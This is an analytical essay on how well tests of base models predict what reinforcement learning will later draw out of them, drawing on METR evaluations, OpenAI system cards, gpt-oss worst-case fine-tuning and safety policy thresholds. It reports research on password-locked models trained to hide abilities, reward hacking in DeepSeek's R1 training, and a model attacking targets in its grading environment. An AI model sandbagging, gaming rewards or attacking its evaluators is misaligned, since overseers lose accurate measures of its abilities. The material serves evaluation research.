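In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year, which would have added only 4 points over those six months. On this measure, o1 was more than a year ahead of the old trend.

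Epoch notes that the faster pace roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, but this evidence rests on timing alone. The estimated turning point comes five months before o1-preview, though a statistical fit can't date the change precisely. The index also can't be used to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of anything else OpenAI changed, because the company never identified o1's base model.

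There is a good case that all this was foreseeable. By the middle of 2023, it was public that training a model on its own successful reasoning worked on small problems, that a GPT-4 base model could produce correct solutions to most MATH problems, and that OpenAI considered reinforcement learning the natural next step. Papers in 2024 then showed how much of a model's ability is missed when it gets only one attempt at each problem. o1 required no new principle, and in 2023 it would have been reasonable to give even odds to a large improvement within two years.

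There is also a good case against this. None of OpenAI's papers discussed here predicted a score or a date for the next advance, and its researchers later described years of failed attempts and a result that surprised at least one of them. The papers also seem more predictive in hindsight because they are the ones that led to later progress. In 2023 a reader might just as reasonably have expected progress to come from human judgements of each reasoning step, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* recommended.

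Each case is right about part of the prediction. The direction was clear and the method was one of a few serious candidates, but the size of the gain on hard problems was nearly impossible to predict from published evidence. The obvious check, majority voting, would have wrongly suggested a small gain, because it barely improves GPT-4o's AIME score. For planning, the size and date of the gain matter most.

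### Forecasting the rest of a run

Developers have since become much better at predicting how a run will continue. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on the problem. They describe the score R after an amount of computing C as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

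Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 2,000 processor-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 40% after 2,000 hours, 52% after 8,000 and 57.6% after 32,000. The first fourfold increase in computing adds 12 percentage points, and the second adds 5.6.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 processor-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, though on newer processors. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and extrapolated the rest. For a larger Llama model, they used the first 16,000 hours to predict the next 29,000. Both runs stayed close to their predicted curves. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that agreed to within about two percentage points.

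This result is impressive, but the method predicts only the score on problems held back from the collection the model trained on. AIME scores rose along with that score in the main run. With small batches, however, results on outside benchmarks stalled while the predicted score kept improving. The method also works only for stable runs, and some of the training recipes the team tried broke down when run for longer.

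The ceiling is harder to predict than the next part of the curve. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the gain is approximately (A − R₀) × (C / C_mid)^B, so a run with a high ceiling and a large C_mid looks almost the same as one with a lower ceiling and a smaller C_mid. For example, if B is 1, a run that will eventually gain 30 points and has a C_mid of 10,000 hours gains 2.7 points in the first 1,000 hours, while one that will gain 60 points and has a C_mid of 20,000 hours gains 2.9. By 100,000 hours, the first has gained 27 points and the second 50.

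*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that this is a practical problem, because scores usually level off far beyond the length of most runs outside the largest laboratories. Before then, a simple formula with no ceiling, in which the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, fits just as well. Extrapolations to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and less so in programming and planning.

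The ceiling also depends on the training setup, so it doesn't measure the base model's latent ability. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which reduced a rounding problem. In other experiments, they raised it by allowing longer responses.

Most importantly, the curve can be fitted only after somebody has started the run. Khatri and colleagues generally ignore the first 1,500 processor-hours because the curve fits badly there, and they leave prediction across base models and amounts of pretraining to future work. OpenAI could perhaps have fitted such a curve to o1 partway through training, since its published graph of AIME scores rises smoothly, but in 2022 nobody had a comparable run to fit.

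### Forecasting from the base model

Predicting a run's outcome before it starts requires measuring something about the base model, and the most natural candidate is pass@k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to snapshots from early in a model's pretraining and found that those with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. It suggests pass@k as a test that takes little compute for whether reinforcement learning is worth trying.

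Developers often fine-tune a model just before reinforcement learning, but the score after fine-tuning is a worse guide to the final score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), using more fine-tuning examples improved Mistral models both before and after reinforcement learning. It greatly improved Qwen3 models' scores before reinforcement learning but made no difference to their final scores. Fine-tuning for longer on the same examples sometimes made the final model worse.

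A correlation between scores before and after training can be less useful than it looks, because strong models tend to stay strong. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, separates the final score from the improvement. He collected eighteen trained versions, most from other groups, of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which had already been distilled from R1. For competition problems that each starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts, he asked which ones the model would solve more often after training.

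Some of this is chance, so Duan first worked out how well any forecast could do. Separate runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same problems, which means the pattern is largely predictable in principle. He then tested signals available before training, including the starting model's success rate and the probability it gave to a correct solution. The best of them, alone or combined, captured 30% of the predictable variation in improvement for one model and 24% for the other. Final accuracy was easier to predict, with figures of 54% and 58%.

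The best single signal for both models was whether a larger model in the same family could solve the problem. When another group had already trained a version of the same model, the improvements in that version predicted those in a new run better than the best signal from the starting model in 17 of 18 cases. This is useful to anyone repeating a known kind of training, but it would not have helped with o1, because no earlier version existed outside OpenAI.

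*What Will Post-Training Fix?* leaves out the problems that a base model never solves in its samples, although forecasts would be most valuable for those problems. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies rare successes in a small artificial game. Whether reinforcement learning taught a model a new action in the game depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to include a success with that action, a number the experimenters could estimate before training.

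One formula fitted all thirteen training recipes in that study. It also predicted a recipe left out of the fit, if it lay between recipes that were included. It failed for lower learning rates and new model sizes outside the range. The experimenters could not yet test it on a real pretrained model, because Olmo 3 did not play whole games reliably enough.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring, before training, how often the base model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts and how reliably it carries out each necessary step when that step is set up for it. A model that does well on both should mainly become more consistent with training. A model that can do the steps but never combines them needs easier combinations or some worked examples first, and one that can't do the steps needs more teaching.

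Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models. Some that could do every step reliably still learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a full solution. A modest amount of training on combinations changed that. A model that has all the component skills therefore won't necessarily learn to combine them under every kind of training.

The method needs a correct list of the steps, which is easy to write for an artificial task but hard for an olympiad problem with several possible solutions. Qu suggests getting the list from people or from a stronger model. For the most capable model, there may be no stronger model to supply it, and a new ability may first appear in a solution that uses steps nobody listed.

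V3-Base could already solve many hard MATH problems, so Qu's scheme would have correctly predicted that reinforcement learning had plenty of existing ability to draw out. The scheme could not have predicted the final score from the base model alone, since V3 and R1-Zero share that base and ended up nearly 40 points apart on AIME 2024.

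## Attempts to measure a model's full ability before release

A developer that cannot predict which abilities further training will bring out of a model can still try to elicit them before release. OpenAI and several outside groups do this mainly for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They usually test the post-trained model, but most of their methods would also work on a base model.

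### The elicitation gap

A model may score low on such a test because it can't do the task or because the tester hasn't found the right way to ask. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having an ability if it does the task well with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. They point out that this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because there may be a better prompt that nobody has found.

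The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what better elicitation would have obtained from the same model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38 points higher when given the question alone than when given DeepSeek's template. A tester who used only that template would therefore have had a gap of at least 38 points, and possibly more, since nobody knows the best possible prompt.

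The gap between a model's measured score and its full ability also depends on which methods of drawing out that ability count. If a long run of reinforcement learning counts, V3-Base's starting score of 15.6% on AIME 2024 understated its ability by at least 62 points. If only prompting counts, the gap is unknown, because DeepSeek did not publish a search for better prompts.

Testers usually start with better prompts and repeated attempts. They may then give the model tools, such as a web browser or a terminal, and a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model in a loop and feeds it the results of its actions. Fine-tuning takes more work, but it can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests or give it practice at the task.

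METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, advises testers on how far to go in drawing out a model's abilities. Its *Autonomy Evals Guide* tells them to look through the model's failures and correct those that seem easy to fix, to see how well the model would do without them. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do this within a month. It warns that the result may be too high if testers mistake real failures for fixable ones, or too low if an easily removed limitation never shows up as a specific failure. METR wrote the advice for risks from autonomous systems but suggests that it could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's abilities (METR, 2024).

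The second warning applies especially to base models. A tester can spot a badly formatted command and correct it, but when a base model gets an olympiad problem wrong, it looks bad at mathematics. The tester would have no way to see from the answer that eight days of reinforcement learning could change that.

### OpenAI's ratings of GPT-4o and o1-preview

In 2024 OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories of risk. Its own policy allowed it to release a model only if the model rated Medium or below after safety measures were added. It published the *GPT-4o System Card* on 8 August 2024 and the card for o1-preview on 12 September.

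| Category | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low (biological only) | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium, marginally | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Low |

Only the second category changed. OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI judged that the model could not enable non-experts to reproduce one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills.

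The o1-preview card gives scores for both models on several biology tests. The o1-preview scores come from a version without the final safety training, which would have made it refuse some questions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Judges found its answer more accurate than an expert's | 51.5% | 72.4% |
| Judges found its answer easier to carry out in a laboratory | 54.1% | 74.3% |
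| Finding faults in laboratory protocols | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| Planning molecular cloning | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| Obscure practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% |

The gains were large on long answers and fault-finding but absent on cloning, though the cloning test had only 33 questions. OpenAI's claim of a non-trivial improvement in practical knowledge is doubtful. Five weeks earlier, it had reported 69% for GPT-4o on what appears to be the same test, using a majority vote of 10 answers instead of 32, so o1-preview may not have improved on it.

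OpenAI has not confirmed that the two models share a base model, so the change from Low to Medium between the two cards could come partly from different pretraining as well as reasoning training. Even if they do share one, GPT-4o's rating was, as far as anyone can tell, correct for GPT-4o. It would have misled only someone who took it as a rating of everything OpenAI could make from the same base.

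OpenAI tried to draw out GPT-4o's abilities. It used "custom training where relevant", and in biology it gave experts and novices a special version that answered risky questions without refusing. In a commentary also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, a critic saw no mention of fine-tuning in the tests, but overlooked the phrase "custom training". OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to train GPT-4o to reason, which is very different from removing refusals.

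Small differences between versions also mattered. OpenAI ran most of its tests on a near-final version of o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges within 12 attempts, while the final version solved 43.0%. The score on laboratory protocols rose from 73.1% to 81% between the two versions. A tester who tested only the near-final version would have had a substantial elicitation gap, even with no mistakes in the testing.

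*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes the Medium rating, asking what evidence OpenAI had that o1-preview couldn't help novices with laboratory work when the company was still developing a hands-on test of this. A High rating would have blocked the release until OpenAI added safeguards. Written tests can't settle whether a model can help novices, since a model that answers questions about laboratory work well might still be of little use to a beginner in the lab.

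### Outside tests of o1-preview

METR had even less time. It received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. It ran the model as an agent on multi-step tasks, including software and research.

With METR's simple standard scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models. It made sensible plans but used tools and responded to feedback poorly. METR then adapted the scaffold, such as by having the model choose among several options at each step. The adapted agent performed about as well as one built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the standard scaffold had disadvantaged o1-preview more than the others.

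A few days' work had moved o1-preview from behind the other models to level with the best of them. METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations, and METR expected better results from more computing per task or a little fine-tuning. That December, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested a version of the full o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Like METR, they used agent-based tests and tested the reasoning model instead of its base.

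In June 2025 METR published results for DeepSeek's models alongside its earlier results. It used the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that an agent completes half the time.

| Model | 50% time horizon | METR's range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 4–18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 minutes | 9–35 |
| o1-preview | 22 minutes | 11–40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 minutes | 14–51 |
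| o1 | 39 minutes | 18–82 |

All of these are now far behind the best score on METR's measure, which Epoch AI lists as more than 17 hours. Comparing V3 and R1 is still useful because they share a base. R1's AIME score is double V3's, but its time horizon is only about 46% longer, and the ranges overlap so much that the real difference in time horizon could be zero.

Training on mathematics and programming contests may have improved performance on long software tasks less than on contests, or R1 may have been capable of more than METR measured. METR spent about one workday on eliciting each DeepSeek model's abilities, less than it had spent on some earlier models, and says that another scaffold might work much better. A standard scaffold had already worked badly with o1-preview, another reasoning model. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

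### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. OpenAI can't withdraw the models or control what others train them to do, so testing only the released versions would have missed much of the risk. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

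The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser and, separately, hacking-competition challenges using a terminal.

The team compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both areas. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio helped run four more biology tests.

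In biology, the training raised scores substantially. On one set of long questions, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the experts' 20%. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and using the browser. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, but about the same on average on SecureBio's tests. It generally outscored the other open models, often by a small margin.

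After the training, scores on professional-level cybersecurity challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. On simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps together, every model scored 0% without hints. Imitating another model's successful solutions and choosing among several actions at each step added less than four percentage points. In most failures, the model wasted time, misused its tools or gave up too early, which had little to do with security.

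Repeated attempts helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching a copy of the software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This was a far more serious attempt to close the elicitation gap than anything in the GPT-4o card. It also had weaknesses, several of which Wallace and colleagues list. The training sets were fairly small, the scaffolds were simple, and further pretraining on biology text might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. They have some reassuring evidence about pretraining.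 OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology text in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without this reduction.

OpenAI didn't retrain the competing open models, so it underestimated the worst that they could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is the safer direction for an error. The comparison with o3 is more worrying. If OpenAI failed to elicit o3's full ability and so rated it too low, a model that scored just below o3 could also have been more dangerous than its rating. OpenAI was also judging a product that it wanted to release, although METR and SecureBio commented on the study.

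The biggest limitation of Wallace and colleagues' work as evidence about base models is that they started with gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already given extensive reinforcement learning. They did not expect further reinforcement learning to change the model's general abilities dramatically. Their small gains in cybersecurity are therefore no evidence that a similar run would have added little to a model without prior reinforcement learning.

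### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all these tests, the model's full ability is unknown, so testers can't tell how much of it they missed. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability. The models learned to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with it.

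Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that call for a long answer, such as mathematics and programming. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. In a separate experiment, tiny models that had learned to hide the ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as models that had learned to hide it later.

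Training on examples left the model's performance below its hidden level when many of the examples were wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well, no matter how many examples the team used. This is a serious limitation for the most advanced models, since nobody may be able to write good examples of something that only the model can do.

Reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did badly on competition mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, a weak model that hardly ever solves such problems, because it had too few successes to reinforce. When the model produced random tokens instead of weak answers, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

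These password-locked models are an easier case than a real base model because Greenblatt and colleagues had trained them to do each task well. The password hid a complete, practised skill, whereas naturally hidden abilities may be less prominent. A base model may have only the parts of a skill, and Qu's experiments show that a model can have every part and still never combine them. Greenblatt and colleagues also say that their method tests only for abilities that some prompt could draw out, not for those that a large training run might add.

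### The same tests on V3-Base in December 2024

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later, on 20 January 2025. Suppose a tester had received V3-Base on 26 December and wanted to know how well a model made from it might reason.

Tests like those in the GPT-4o system card would have measured performance close to that of DeepSeek-V3, whose AIME score was about half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Removing refusals would not have changed the score, because models don't refuse mathematics problems. The results would have given no indication that the higher score was possible.

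METR's approach would probably have reached the same result in more steps. V3-Base often failed to follow explicit instructions, so an agent built on it would have made many visible and fixable mistakes. Fixing them would have produced something like V3, with a time horizon of around 18 minutes. If METR's estimate of 27 minutes for R1 is right, the tester would have missed little by this measure.

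A tester who had read Greenblatt and colleagues might have tried fine-tuning on a few good examples. The result would have depended almost entirely on where the examples came from. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on ordinary step-by-step solutions, its AIME score fell, and a tester who saw this could easily have concluded that the model had no hidden ability to find. Examples from a reasoning model would have worked much better. Alibaba had released one with readable reasoning, QwQ-32B-Preview, that November. But QwQ scored far below R1-Zero on AIME, and distilled models tended to score below their teachers, so even a model fine-tuned on QwQ's examples would probably have scored well below R1-Zero.

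Reinforcement learning was the only one of these methods likely to show most of what V3-Base could do with further training, and R1-Zero's training run effectively served as that test. The run cost about a fifth of the smallest budget that Wallace and colleagues considered for an attacker. V3-Base could already solve some of the problems, a condition that Greenblatt and colleagues found very important.

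The tester would still have had to choose the right training. Wallace and colleagues trained directly on the dangerous tasks, which made sense for a model that could already reason. A base model that failed nearly every hacking challenge would have earned almost no reward from them, and the tester might have stopped there. To find the ability, the tester would have had to train the model on mathematics and programming first, then test it for dangerous abilities. This was an obvious approach after o1, but DeepSeek hadn't yet published a method, and its own early attempts on smaller models had failed.

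## What tests on a base model can show about its risk

A tester could have measured V3-Base accurately in December 2024 and still learned little about R1-Zero. Cases like this support the more general argument that no score on a base model puts an upper limit on the risk of what people later make from it.

### The argument, and where it could fail

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

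1. Further training costs far less than the base model did, so many more people can afford it.
2. Those people may use methods that the tester doesn't know about.
3. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't take them back.
4. A low score on the base model therefore puts no upper limit on the danger of the systems made from it.

V3-Base fits these premises well. Within a month of publishing its parameters, DeepSeek published R1-Zero and the training recipe. The training run had cost 3.8% as much as pretraining. By then anyone with a copy of V3-Base and enough processors could try the same training. However, R1-Zero's gains were in contest problems, and METR could not confidently distinguish the time horizons of V3 and R1. The episode shows that a low score can be a poor guide to later ability, but it does not show that a harmless base model became dangerous.

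The premise about cost fails when the training needs something that doesn't exist yet. DeepSeek had a strong base model, tens of thousands of suitable problems and a program to mark the answers, but its attempts on two smaller models still failed. Someone who wanted to train a dangerous skill might have to create the practice problems first, which could cost more than the processors.

The premise about unknown methods can't show on its own that a base model is risky, because it applies to every model ever made. Nobody expects $200,000 of clever training to make GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, good at hacking, so something about a base model must limit what later training can do. For example, when Ye and colleagues trained two Qwen models of the same size on the same 817 examples, the older model did far worse than the newer one. The disagreement is about how far the limit lies above the measured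 score.

A developer that keeps a model's parameters private can test the model again after each round of training and withdraw it. Once the parameters are released or stolen, the developer can't recall them. This doesn't make the model more capable, but it removes the usual remedy. It matters less once better open models exist, because an attacker in late 2026 would have little reason to start from V3-Base.

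### The case that base-model tests are informative

People who find R1-Zero less alarming can argue that testers would have several chances to notice dangerous abilities if they developed the way its reasoning did. R1-Zero's gains depended on strong pretraining and were largest where a program could check the answer. They rose gradually while DeepSeek could watch, and sampling the base model would have revealed part of them.

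The evidence on training with checkable answers is good. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the last round of R1's training used rewards based on human preferences in only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use encouraged reward hacking. R1-Zero, by contrast, trained on checkable answers for 10,400 steps. It also got better at recalling obscure facts, which its training did not reward.

Strong pretraining is harder to use as a test. It easily distinguishes GPT-2 from V3-Base, but *OctoThinker* found that extra mid-training could greatly improve the results of reinforcement learning while barely changing the base model's scores.

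To find out whether any of a thousand sampled attempts succeeded, a tester needs a reliable way to check them, and anyone with such a check can also use it as a reward for reinforcement learning. This makes sampling more useful as a test, because it works best in the areas where reinforcement learning is most likely to work with little compute. The exception is a long task that the base model never completes but could learn in stages. A thousand failures on the full task would look reassuring, but a trainer with easier versions of it could still teach the model to complete it.

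### Software exploitation and laboratory biology

How reassuring this is depends on whether success at dangerous tasks can be checked easily and reliably. Success at breaking into software often can be, because a program can run an attempted exploit on a test machine and immediately detect whether it took control.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of this kind on GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of that September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained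 Astra on similar tasks, but the check that scores these attacks could also serve as a reward in training.

A working exploit is only part of an attack. An attacker on a defended network has to chain many steps and avoid detection, and may not get a second try. The retrained gpt-oss scored 0% on simulated networks without hints, although it could solve some individual challenges. Astra came closer to a full attack. In tests led by experts, it chained exploits to escape a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer.

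Automatic checks in this field are also vulnerable, because a model learning to break into computers may break into the one that grades it. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from another hacking evaluation and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Careless training on such tasks could therefore reward attacks on the test.

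In laboratory biology, an experiment takes days or weeks, uses up materials, and can fail because of a contaminated sample even when the instructions were right. R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million marked answers. If a laboratory could run 1,000 experiments at once and each took a week, marking that many answers by experiment would take 5,300 weeks, or about a century.

Trainers could instead use written questions with known answers, as DeepSeek did for science. That might improve a model's knowledge and planning without giving a beginner the skill to carry out the plan. Consistent with this, OpenAI judged that o1-preview could help experts plan but could not make up for a novice's lack of laboratory skill.

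A base model's score is therefore probably a worse guide to its future hacking ability than to the hands-on laboratory help it could give. Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *An Alien Mind* that training in general tends to improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are not. The difference may be smaller for some biological design problems, because software can predict the result and training could use those predictions as rewards, though a model might then learn to exploit the software's errors.

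### A worked safety margin

Developers who are unsure what later training will do to a model can set their warning thresholds well below the dangerous level. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that no team of testers can draw out everything that people on the internet will find after release, and that developers should set their thresholds with this in mind. This argument does not settle how large the margin should be.

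Suppose a policy treats a model as dangerous once it solves 50% of a set of tasks, and a base model solves 15.6%. R1-Zero gained 62.3 points on AIME, and the same gain here would take the model to 77.9%. If the developer allowed for that gain by subtracting it from the threshold, the new threshold would be 50 − 62.3 = −12.3%, and even a model that failed every task would exceed it.

Comparing odds makes more sense than comparing scores, because a score can't go above 100%. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the score. V3-Base's odds on AIME were 0.156/0.844, or 0.185, and R1-Zero's were 0.779/0.221, or 3.52, so training multiplied the odds by about 19. A model at the 50% threshold has odds of 1. If training multiplied a base model's odds by the same factor, the model would need to start with odds of 1/19, or a score of about 5%, to reach that threshold.

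The same calculation gives very different alarms for other tests of the same two models.

| Test | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Odds multiplied by | Starting score that would reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% | 19.1 | 5% |
| SimpleQA | 20.1% | 30.3% | 1.7 | 37% |
| MMLU | 87.1% | 88.8% | 1.2 | 46% |
| IF-Eval | 58.6% | 46.6% | 0.6 | 62% |

Based on one training run, an alarm would thus be justified when a base model scores 5% on competition mathematics or 46% on exam knowledge. R1-Zero got worse at following instructions, so a base model would have to start at 62% on that task to finish at 50%. A tester with new hacking or biology tasks doesn't know which row they most resemble, and training may not multiply the odds by the same amount from every starting point.

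The result also depends on the model and the prompt. A similarly long run took Qwen2.5-32B to only 47.0% on AIME, just under the hypothetical threshold. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score ranged from 0% to 38.2% depending on the prompt, so the wording alone could have determined whether the model triggered a 5% alarm. A model that scores zero would not trigger any alarm, even if training in stages could teach it the task.

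Developers have to estimate the margin from experiments in the area of concern. They could train the model on the dangerous tasks for a while and measure how much its score changes, which is roughly what Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. With a base model, it would be wise to train it in general reasoning first.

### What the rules require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three call for tests that bring out a model's full abilities, typically before release, during training and after release. The policies differ in what prompts a new round of testing, and a training run as small as R1-Zero's can happen between rounds without prompting a new one.

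OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the policy behind its risk ratings, called for tests at least every time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI would also fine-tune the model for dangerous abilities before testing it. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the short interval because the ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so risk could also change within a threefold increase. By comparison, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run added about 4% to the compute used to train its base model.

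OpenAI's April 2025 revision instead applies mainly to models the company plans to release and to updates with unexpectedly large gains. It calls for tests on a version that rarely refuses, with the best scaffolds available. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a calendar rule as well as a compute rule because the company had no good measure of what post-training adds. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one built around regular risk reports. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests with a safety buffer. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, senior safety bodies review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

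Governments mostly judge a model's risk by the computing power used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training, including post-training, has used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and also counts later reinforcement learning. The usual estimate for V3-Base is 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run would bring the total to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ if operations rise in proportion to processor-hours.

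Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies another party's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than about a third as much compute as the original training, as a rule of thumb. R1-Zero's run would have had to be nearly nine times as large to cross that threshold.

| Rule | What triggers it | Would an R1-Zero-sized run? |
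|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | effective compute doubles | not by raw compute, but very likely by the gain in mathematics |
| OpenAI, 2025 | a planned release, or an update with unexpectedly large gains | yes |
| Anthropic, 2025 | effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of post-training improvements build up | not by raw compute, and the run took only eight days |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | regular early-warning tests | only if a test follows the run |
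| EU, systemic risk | more than 10²⁵ operations in total | no |
| EU, modifying another's model | more than a third of the original compute | no |
| California | more than 10²⁶ operations in total | no |

The compute rules would not have covered R1-Zero at all, and OpenAI's 2025 rule covers such a run only when OpenAI conducts it. A European company that turned V3-Base into a reasoning model would normally not have taken on any of a model provider's duties. However, the European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. The code of practice for such models also calls for developers to allow a margin for later improvements and for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

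In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. The framework covers released models, and some internal models if the risk is that they could get around human oversight. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework, but announced in August that it was rewriting that document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

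### Limits on the base model itself

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a rule based directly on a measurement of base models. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining supplies most of a model's intelligence and that other techniques mainly harness it. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, or equivalently its logarithm, and to use it in shared safety standards. Companies would agree not to pass certain levels until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

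On OpenAI's private collection of code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Striking abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared in models that scored below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate but less than eight months at the new one.

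The history of reasoning models is a serious problem for any limit based on perplexity alone. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI developed o1 in that period, and AIME scores rose from 9.3% to 74.4%, a gain that a limit on perplexity would have almost entirely missed. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and had little text to test on. But Pachocki himself accepts that chain of thought adds ability without lowering perplexity, and he proposes using perplexity alongside other measures.

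Perplexity might still indicate when a base model is ready for a new kind of training. Pachocki identifies GPT-4 as the first model that could use a chain of thought productively. But people worked out these perplexity levels afterwards. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, who says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

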